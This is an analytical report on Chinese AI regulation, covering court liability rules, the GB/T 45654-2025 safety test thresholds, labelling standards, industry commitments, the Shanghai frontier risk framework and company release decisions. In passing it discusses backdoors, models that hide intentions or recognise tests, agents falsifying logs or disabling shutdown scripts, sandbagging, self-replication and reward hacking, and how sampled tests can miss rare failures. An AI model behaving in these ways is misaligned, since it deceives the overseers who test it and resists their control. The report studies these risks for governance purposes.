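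### The Supreme People's Court on liability

A filing settles whether a service may launch, but not who pays if it causes harm. The Supreme People's Court addressed that question on 7 September 2026 in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, an opinion of 24 articles on AI disputes. The opinion creates no new law. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court issued it as a policy document rather than a formal judicial interpretation, though such documents carry significant practical authority.

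Until then, Chinese courts had disagreed about when a provider was liable for infringing output. According to Covington (2026), some courts held the provider liable whatever the cause and considered its control over the output only when setting damages. Others first asked whether the provider was at fault or had taken an active part.

The Supreme People's Court chose ordinary fault liability as the default in Article 3 of its opinion, so unless a statute provides otherwise, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant was careless. Judges should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how large the risk was. They should also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

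Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that physical AI products such as self-driving cars come under product liability, which depends on whether the product had a defect. Generative AI mostly produces information, so liability for it still depends on fault. Its use in medicine or finance raises the provider's duty of care, but the provider is still liable only if it was at fault.

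Agents are hard to classify under this scheme. An agent that deletes a company's accounts does more than produce information, but it isn't a physical product. The fault rule probably applies, so the victim would have to show that someone should have foreseen the deletion. That is hard to show if the deletion surprised the developer too.

Article 7 adapts a rule for ordinary websites to chatbots that defame people or invade their privacy. If a victim sends the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity, the provider becomes liable unless it promptly stops generating the material. The committee that reviewed the draft said courts may also hold companies liable for ignoring obvious infringement, even without a notice, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (*People's Court Daily*, 2026).

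### Standards as evidence of due care

The opinion's general rules on fault and its article on generative AI providers don't mention technical standards or filing, so a company can't defeat a claim just by showing a judge its filing number. But under Article 3, judges are to consider preventive measures and technical possibility. A standard is useful evidence of both, so compliance probably helps a company's case without deciding it.

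The best-known ruling supports this reading. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, as Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG recounts. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the court disregarded the promise because an AI is not a legal person and its offer didn't bind the company.

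The court then asked whether the company had been careless. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists the court's three tests: whether the provider strictly reviewed illegal content, whether it clearly warned users about the tool's limits, and whether it took practical steps to improve accuracy. The company passed all three. The first test is close to what a filing examines, so a provider that has kept the self-assessment and test results from its filing already has evidence for it. The filing helps less with accuracy, which was the user's complaint.

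Liang goes further and says that courts increasingly measure providers against the interim measures and national standards, which seems plausible because judges have few other benchmarks. The Supreme People's Court seems to approve of leniency towards careful developers. Dang reports that the court's president praised the courts in March 2026 for respecting the "margin for error" in innovation, and that the court's annual report cited a case about an error by a generative AI service. But providers do lose some cases, including one mentioned in *People's Court Daily* in which a court held a provider liable after its model invented criminal charges.

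Under Article 7, complying with the standards can't be a complete defence. Suppose a chatbot meets every recommended standard but falsely tells users that a local doctor has been convicted of fraud. The doctor sends the provider a proper notice, and the provider does nothing for a month. The provider would be liable for the resulting harm, however well it did in its filing tests.

A standard can also help someone who sues a company, even if the standard is voluntary. If TC260 recommends a safeguard and most competitors use it, a company that left it out will struggle to argue that the safeguard was technically impossible.

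The opinion comes closest to naming compliance where it discusses open-source software. Judges should consider the type of licence, "safety compliance measures" and how much the supplier disclosed, according to *People's Court Daily* in *以人为本智能向善* (2026). A supplier that gives away a code module and publicly explains the module's functions and security risks may escape liability. It is uncertain how far this protects the developer of an open-weight model, because such a model is more than a code module. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, lists the limits of exemptions for open and closed models among the points that still need work in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026). Fang also thinks the opinion doesn't make clear what standard judges should use to assess fault.

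Good records will matter in any case. Sun notes that a court may presume the other side's claim is true if a party controls electronic data and refuses to produce it without good reason. Zhao adds that a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce its training records and data sources. A developer should already have some of these from its filing.

Few requirements cover misaligned behaviour so far. Until the mandatory standard on agents is finished, neither the victim of a runaway agent nor its developer can cite it to argue about due care, so a judge would have to rely on experts and on what other companies did at the time.

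## What a generative AI service must pass: the basic security requirements

In the self-assessment for a filing, a company checks its service against requirements that TC260 has written in two versions. The first, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is technical document TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025.

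The national standard lists 41 drafting organisations, 23 of which are companies, a much larger share than on TC260's practice guide for AI applications. The companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. Zhipu helped to draft the 2024 document but not the national standard, and Moonshot is on neither list. Several developers that must meet the pass marks therefore had a chance to argue about them.

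### Training data

Clause 4 of the national standard starts with the sources of data. Before collecting from a website, supplier or open dataset, the company checks a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, with the same limit. The company therefore cannot use any posts from a forum where 6% break the rules, even if a filter could have removed the ones that do. The company then filters all the data it has kept, using keywords, human checks or classification models, which sort text and images into categories.

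The company must also document where its data comes from, with licences for open datasets, contracts for data it buys, records of what it collected from the web, and permission from users whose conversations it reuses. It may not collect web pages whose owners have told crawlers not to. It must use several sources for each language and each medium, and combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", a word the drafters don't define.

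For personal information, the company needs each person's consent or another legal basis. The English translation (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) makes this rule look stricter than it is, because it has "and" where the Chinese text has "or" (或者). In a note to the translation, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given China's fierce competition and fast model releases. The doubt seems fair for data from the open web, where a company could hardly trace every author.

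Clause 4 also covers annotators, the people who label the model's training examples. They must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an exam, and they may not review their own work. A second person must approve every example that teaches the model to give safer answers. TC260-003 also required companies to give annotators enough time for each task, but the national standard does not.

### The model and the service

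Clause 5 covers the model. During training, the company must treat output safety as one of its main measures of quality. At least 90% of outputs must then be acceptable in a test. The model must refuse questions that are plainly extreme or that try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. The company must also improve accuracy and usefulness, but the drafters set no pass mark for either.

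The clause closest to misalignment requires companies to check regularly for backdoors and remove any they find, for instance by further training. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes a model behave differently than it ordinarily does. Detecting a model that hides its intentions is a similar problem, since the bad behaviour appears only under certain conditions. But the assessor reads only the company's detection plan and records, so a company with a poor detection method would still comply if its records were in order.

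After an important update, the company must itself reassess the model. This partly addresses the worry that filing results soon go out of date, though the drafters don't define "important".

Clause 6 covers the service around the model. A provider has to screen what users type, employ enough staff to monitor the service, handle complaints, keep backups and protect children. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on their conversations, and if the option is in a menu, it should take no more than four clicks to reach. For use in medicine, finance, public security or automatic control, the provider needs protective measures of its own choosing that fit the risk.

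The two versions share most of their content, but the differences show what the drafters came to regard as essential.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's foundation model | The provider may build only on a filed model | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering prohibited material | Suspend service after three times in a row or five times in a day | The provider sets and publishes its own limits |
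| Information that China blocks online | Not allowed as training data | No separate rule |
| Supply of chips, software and computing power | The provider assesses how secure the supply is | No such rule |
| Backdoors | No such rule | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | No such rule | Activation through official channels, a local content filter, and updates |
| Long-term risks | Providers must pay close attention to them | No such rule |

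TC260 had already dropped the rule on foundation models from the May 2024 draft of the national standard. Geopolitechs called this a clear policy shift because it let companies fine-tune foreign open models such as Llama 3 for their own services. It said the change followed criticism from industry and many experts.

### The 31 risks

An appendix in both versions lists 31 risks in five groups. All five groups define what counts as an unacceptable output, and the first four also define "illegal and unhealthy" training data.

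| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
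| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
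| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content; content that is no help to the user |

Only the first three risks in the first group are political in a narrow sense. Regulators in many countries would recognise most of the others, such as discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal data. But counting the risks understates the weight of politics, because the tests concentrate on the 17 risks in the first two groups. A company's list of blocked keywords and the questions its model must refuse have to cover only those 17. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of them, but only 20 for each of the other 14.

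None of the 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks, deception by the model or loss of control. A tester could still fail instructions for making a nerve agent as a danger to health or, depending on the wording, as promotion of terrorism. But the tester judges whether the text is acceptable and doesn't check whether the instructions would work. A useless recipe therefore fails, and a refusal passes even if the model could have given a working one. This is sensible for a public chatbot, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

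The test also doesn't distinguish deception from error. If a model tells a hospital that an unsafe drug is safe, the tester can record seriously inaccurate content, whether the model made a mistake or had learned to mislead people. A developer would need to respond very differently in each case.

### The numerical tests

All the main numbers in TC260-003 are also in the current standard. The table lists them from the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, along with the changes since 2024.

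| Item | Current number | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Reject it if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy | None |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items; 96% acceptable | Now 4,000 for each medium, such as text or video |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data; 98% acceptable | Now 10% of each medium |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 words, with 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second; weekly updates | None |
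| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions; monthly updates | Must now cover every medium and language the service offers |
| Outputs | At least 1,000 questions per round; 90% acceptable | Two rounds, one by people and one by software, instead of three |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500, sample of at least 300; at least 95% refused | Bank must now cover every medium and language |
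| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500, sample of at least 300; at most 5% refused | Bank must now cover every medium and language |

Most of these numbers are formally less binding than they were in 2024. In TC260-003, the pass rates were requirements, and so was the list of risks, which was a normative appendix. In the national standard, both appendices are "informative" (资料性), meaning reference material. Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for outputs are pass marks in the main text. A company could formally propose another way to test refusals, but it would have little reason to when officials already have the reference method.

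Two things explain why a country that controls political speech so closely allows a seemingly generous 10% failure rate. The company tests the model's raw output, before any filtering, so users should see fewer of the failures. The test questions are also about the 31 risks, which come up much less often in ordinary conversations.

A model that refuses everything would easily pass the first refusal test, and it would probably do well on the test of outputs too, since a refusal rarely contains anything prohibited. But it would fail the second refusal test, which consists of questions the model should answer. There are at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A chatbot therefore has to answer a question about how the National People's Congress works but refuse a request for help in overthrowing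 it, so it can't pass both tests by refusing whenever a user mentions politics.

A model can pass on average while failing completely on one subject. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 about terrorism and extremism, and its model gives an unacceptable answer to all 50. A sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those questions. If the model does well on everything else, it will score around 97% and pass comfortably. A minimum score for each of the 31 risks would prevent this, but the standard doesn't set one.

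The company also writes the questions itself. Under clause 5, it may use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then to test it again, and the standard doesn't require it to keep separate questions for the final assessment. Training a model on the test questions will inflate its score. The questions that officials ask during filing are a useful check because the company hasn't seen them.

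### How the company reports the results

Under the national standard, the assessor carries out specified checks for each requirement and compares the findings with a list of expected results. If any compulsory result is missing, the company doesn't comply with that requirement. Many checks are of documents, such as policies, training records and logs. The assessor also samples data, questions the model, tries the opt-out button, and interviews the people in charge of intellectual property and monitoring.

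Under TC260-003, a company could do the safety assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The report gave an overall verdict on whether the company met the requirements fully, partly or not at all. For each requirement it failed, the company had to explain why or prove that it had used a different safeguard with the same effect. At least three responsible people had to sign an in-house assessment: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. The national standard leaves out the signatures and the overall verdict, although the filing authorities can still ask for both.

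### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

The output test is good at measuring common failures. Suppose 88% of a model's answers are acceptable, slightly below the 90% pass mark. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, the expected number of acceptable ones is 880, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. The model needs 900 to pass, which is almost two standard deviations above the expected number, so it will pass about 3% of the time.

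A model whose true rate is 90% passes about half the time, and one at 92% passes about 99% of the time. The test therefore separates good models from poor ones within a few percentage points. A second round makes a weak model even less likely to pass by luck.

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 interactions has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of appearing at least once in a test of 1,000. Even if it appeared once, the model could produce another 99 unacceptable outputs and still pass. Yet a service with a million interactions a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times daily.

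A larger sample would be of limited help. Testers would need about 30,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Software could mark that many short answers, but running 30,000 long tasks with an agent would cost far more. The pass mark would also have to change so that a single confirmed case, such as an agent disabling its shutdown script, led to an investigation.

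Sampling suits content control because failures are fairly frequent, testers can recognise most of them from the text alone, and the harm grows roughly in line with the number of bad answers. If a model produces insulting stereotypes in 2% of answers instead of 4%, the harm falls by about half, and a filter can remove many of the rest. An average means much less when one event could do most of the damage, as with an agent that has access to a power grid and behaves acceptably 99.9% of the time.

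In the method's defense, companies fill the question bank with questions likely to cause trouble, so a failure that is rare in daily use may be common in the test. The same approach could work for some severe risks. If TC260 added 50 questions about making pathogens, the test would quickly reveal a model that answered them freely. But that model would still pass unless the drafters also set a separate pass mark for those questions.

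That wouldn't be enough to detect misaligned behaviour, which may depend on circumstances that a list of questions can't reproduce. An agent might falsify its logs only during a long task, when it expects to be shut down, and a model that recognises tests could pass a sample of any size. Testers have to deliberately create situations that could trigger the behaviour, as specialised tests of frontier risk try to do.

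### The passage on long-term risks

TC260 did address these dangers in 2024, in the general provisions of TC260-003. It told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

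The final national standard doesn't contain this passage or any equivalent in its clauses, list of risks or assessment methods. The May 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had already replaced the passage in its main text with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

The loss made little difference to companies. The passage was in chapter 4 of TC260-003, and the safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a chatbot could have passed in the same way if TC260 had kept the wording. Providers had to pay attention to self-replicating AI, but they didn't have to report what they had done about it. TC260-003 included no test and didn't define how much attention was enough.

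Keeping the passage would still have had some value. A company's safety team could have cited it when asking for time and money to test for deception. A regulator could have cited it when asking a developer what it knew about its model's ability to help with weapons. After an accident, a victim could have used it as evidence that a careful provider should have considered the risk.

The drafters gave no reason for the removal. They may have wanted the national standard to contain only requirements an assessor could check. That would fit the final text, which gives a method and an expected result for almost every requirement. But it would not explain every cut, since an assessor could easily have checked whether a company had built on a filed model.

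TC260 may instead have decided that the subject belonged in the governance framework. Version 1.0 of the framework, which discussed AI that copies itself and seeks power, came out less than four months after the draft. That timing makes the explanation plausible and suggests that TC260 had not lost interest in the danger. But the committee removed the danger from a document used in deciding whether a chatbot may launch, and left it in one that no company has to follow. A developer can now comply with the national standard without checking whether its model would deceive its testers or resist a shutdown.

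### How labelling became mandatory

Labeling requirements developed in the opposite direction, from a general principle to a mandatory standard. The deep synthesis provisions of 2022 already required labels on some AI-generated material. TC260 then issued a practice guide on how to label it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists this guide as a supporting document for the 2023 measures on generative AI. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued more detailed binding rules in its *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

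The CAC issued the measures jointly with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The technical details are in standard GB 45438-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which took effect on the same day as the measures.

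The standard has two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label:

- Text carries a notice such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" mark, at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between.
- On an image, the notice is at an edge or corner, and its characters are at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.
- A video needs a notice of the same relative size in its opening frames, for at least two seconds. In a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high.
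- Audio has a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information kept with the content. It records whether the content is definitely, possibly or suspected to be AI-generated, and identifies the service that made it and the platform that spread it. Under the measures, app stores must check an AI service's labelling materials, and providers must submit them when they file an algorithm.

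Labelling was a good candidate for a mandatory standard because it was easy to inspect, the CAC already had the legal power to enforce it, and the industry had a guide to practise with. Whether a standard becomes binding depends far less on how severe the danger is than on whether a ministry wants the rule and someone can say exactly what compliance requires.

The labels are still fairly easy to lose. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but a screenshot of an AI-generated picture normally does not keep the original metadata. A digital watermark in the picture might survive, but GB 45438 only allows watermarks and does not require them.

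## What firms and laboratories promise about frontier risks

Since the national standard dropped its passage on AI that deceives people or copies itself, developers have largely decided for themselves how to handle these risks. Many have signed pledges organised by an industry alliance, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a risk framework for them to use. The way companies have released particular models is better evidence of whether they intend to keep their pledges.

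### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). MIIT guides the alliance, and CAICT announced the pledge. The signatories include most of the large developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax, SenseTime, iFlytek, 01.AI and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The other six are Ant, 360, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile.

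Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun are not among the 17 signatories. The alliance called these the "first" companies to sign, so it evidently expected more, but it is unclear whether either company has joined since.

Of the six commitments, those on data and infrastructure cover ordinary cybersecurity. The commitment on testing requires red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults, before each release or update. For large models, the testing priorities are understanding, reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Even thorough tests of these would not necessarily show whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

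On transparency, signatories promise to describe what a model can and can't do, and to warn the public of risks in model documentation, service agreements or elsewhere, but they don't promise to publish test results. The research commitment comes closest to addressing misalignment. Signatories promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots and share what they find, but they don't say what they would do if the findings were bad.

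Many of these promises resemble commitments made abroad. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Chinese text is similar enough to the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, to suggest that they directly inspired it.

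The main difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one. The Chinese signatories promise only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence for exceeding them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to reassure technology companies still recovering from its crackdown. The Chinese text also has a line on safety measures for open-source releases, which matters more for Chinese developers than for most of the Seoul group.

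Monitoring is weak. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text names no auditor and sets no deadline or penalty. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* wrote that DeepSeek and other signatories had described on a CAICT website in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments. The same reader said that a supposed second round of commitments was only the alliance's work plan. The comment is anonymous and therefore poor evidence, and even if it is right, self-reported compliance is a weak check.

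The commitments could still become a basis for regulation. The alliance's working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says these became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

A mandatory standard on agents is now under way, and its drafters may well be the next to borrow from promises that large companies have already made. In early February 2026, around the time of the first official warning about OpenClaw, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the alliance, according to AI Safety in China. The alliance then concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests.

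### The Shanghai framework

The alliance's commitments lack the red lines that are central to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in 2025. The latest version, 2.0, came out in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

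Version 2.0 sets red lines for five kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The laboratory uses different categories for its own tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, five of which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated in version 1.5 of the report in February 2026.

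Three of the seven areas are about misuse: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. The other four are mostly about models acting against people's wishes. Shanghai AI Lab lists them as scheming (which includes "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test), AI research outside human control, self-replication, and collusion between agents to commit fraud.

A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, such as a test result showing that a model has gained an ability it would need to cause that outcome. To judge how close a model is, the developer considers three things together:

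- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and who oversees it
- the threat source, which could be a criminal, a careless user or the model itself
- the enabling capability, above all any "bottleneck" ability without which the harm couldn't happen

Tse and colleagues also use a fourth factor, society's resilience. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where hospitals and power companies repair their systems quickly. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year.

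The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. The consequences differ for open-weight models because the developer loses control of the model once people can download it.

| Zone | Model that the developer hosts | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow the effects through feedback |
| Yellow | Release with extra safeguards and authorisation, such as identity checks on users, filters and monitoring | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers first, or offer only a hosted version for now |
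| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

If a developer discovers only after release that an open-weight model belongs in the red zone, it can't take the model back. It has to rely on hosting platforms and others who might limit the damage.

### One risk worked through

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. Someone could use the model to break into a hospital's network. The test scores below are invented.

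The developer first identifies who could use the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user can't retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards and upload the modified model for anyone to run. The developer therefore has to plan for the most capable attackers, even if it is mainly worried about ordinary users.

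The next step, turning a known flaw into a working attack, is the bottleneck here. With its safeguards intact, the model completes 1 of 100 such tasks and refuses the rest. After the testers retrain it to stop refusing, it completes 30. The second result is the relevant one for an open-weight model, though the first may be a fair guide for a hosted model.

The developer also compares the new model with what attackers already have. If the best downloadable model completes 28 tasks after the same treatment, the release adds little, but if it completes only 5, the release adds a lot and the new model probably belongs in the yellow zone. The developer might then give it to security companies first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the weights. If the retrained model could by itself carry out an entire attack on a well-defended hospital, the developer would presumably treat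 that as a red line and suspend the release.

This comparison can miss risk that builds up gradually. If each new model completes two or three more tasks than the last, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases attackers are far better equipped. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend, but they set no limit at which releases should stop. They also want a "holistic judgment" of the four factors instead of a separate test for each, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

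A developer in a hurry has an incentive to choose the lower zone. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for open models stronger than the best closed ones, but the recommendation would not cover most Chinese models. According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, want a permanent national centre to assess the risks of open-source models. Such a centre could at least judge every company by the same standard.

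Keeping a model in the yellow zone is harder than it looks from the table. Safety training is the main protection that stays with published weights, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has also broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, according to Tse and colleagues, though the model could still look the material up.

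The companion covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and promise to add it if that changes. This reasoning is not entirely convincing. If a model starts resisting shutdown, its developer can withdraw a hosted version everywhere at once, but nobody can withdraw thousands of downloaded copies. The red line for loss of control in version 2.0 still applies, so a developer would have to catch the problem before release, using tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

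### Who has adopted it

Z.ai has come closest of any commercial developer. Three of the companion's eight contributors work there, and the companion uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0. But it is a set of recommendations for developers in general, and Z.ai doesn't commit in it to withholding any of its own models.

Even this is a change from a year earlier. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) had the entry "No safety framework publicly found" for three developers, which the column headings in the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) show were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments 18 months before. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of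 the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

It is harder to say whether the framework has influenced TC260. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9, so the laboratory can easily bring its ideas to the committee. The entry on deceptive models in TC260's version 3.0 also covers behaviour that the laboratory had been testing for since 2025. But TC260's version 1.0 discussed loss of control before the laboratory's framework existed, and TC260 and the laboratory may have drawn on the same international research.

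The framework's most distinctive idea, a threshold that triggers a decision about release, has no counterpart in the TC260 texts. None of the committee's five risk grades requires a developer to withhold a model. There is clearer evidence of borrowing from TC260. Tse and colleagues cite its recommendation that model providers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of a downloaded model.

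### Three decisions by companies

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues write that vetted partners got access first, followed by broader access and an API, and then the weights, once Z.ai had finished its safety evaluations.

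This is almost exactly what the framework recommends for the yellow zone. However, the companion came out three months later and presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so Z.ai helped write the standard by which its own release looks good. Version 2.0 was already available in August, but there is no sign that Z.ai consulted it.

The filing rules don't clearly cover the publication of weights, so the delay went beyond what the CAC required. The benefit probably came from the head start it gave partners. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and each one that maintainers fixed before the release left attackers one fewer to use. The stronger safeguards probably helped less, because Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release.

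Two weeks is also a short time to repair widely used software. Z.ai had created much of the risk by training GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks. It argued that defenders need open tools too, and Hugging Face's use of an earlier GLM model to investigate the OpenAI intrusion supports that argument. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

AI Safety in China reported on 29 October 2026 that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Moonshot wasn't one of the first signatories of the alliance's pledge, so whether a company signed is not a reliable guide to its conduct. If the restrictions are part of Moonshot's service, they don't apply to copies of Kimi that people run themselves.

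Two weeks earlier, the newsletter had reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The alliance's first commitment, which ByteDance's cloud business signed in 2024, calls for a specialised team and a named leader. The department may have replaced earlier teams, so its creation doesn't prove that ByteDance had ignored the commitment. The department's effect will depend on whether it can delay a release, as Z.ai's testing did.

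### Nine results in 857 releases

These decisions concern a handful of models. The American research firm SemiAnalysis counted safety disclosures more broadly in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, published on 8 October 2026. The count covered models released from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The figures are in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

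| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result that matched the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| **Total** | **857** | |

SemiAnalysis counted only published tests, so a low number doesn't mean that 848 models reached the public untested. Companies may have run tests privately, as they must to file a public chatbot.

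The total also averages about 95 releases per company, or roughly 17 a year, so it must include many variants and minor models. Few readers would expect a full safety report for each of those. Counting only each company's strongest model of the year would be more informative about frontier risks, and the share might be higher. But a safety result can be about offensive language, so outsiders may learn little about deception or weapons even from the nine.

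Even with these reservations, the number is very low. Seven of the nine companies signed the alliance's commitments, counting ByteDance through Volcano Engine. They could comply with the wording of the transparency commitment without publishing any results, because it only requires warnings about risks. If a company publishes no results, outsiders have only its word that it did the red-teaming it promised.

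### Compliance or conviction

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as an obligation to the regulator rather than a research priority of their own. He bases this view on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. By his account, developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

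Several of the people Graylin met blamed American chip controls, arguing that laboratories short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They are probably partly right, since long tests of agents use a lot of computing power. But the argument also suits companies that want more chips, and publishing the results of tests they have already run would take no computing power.

Competition gives firms another reason to do only what the rules require. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. Liu continues his work anyway, because other companies would build the same models if he slowed down. The post is one employee's opinion, and his main fear is that a few companies will control the best AI, but a laboratory considering a delay faces the same competitive pressure.

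The evidence of change is more recent than Graylin's conversations. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, and the reports on Moonshot and ByteDance came in October. AI Safety in China also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking in agents, which no filing test measures. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

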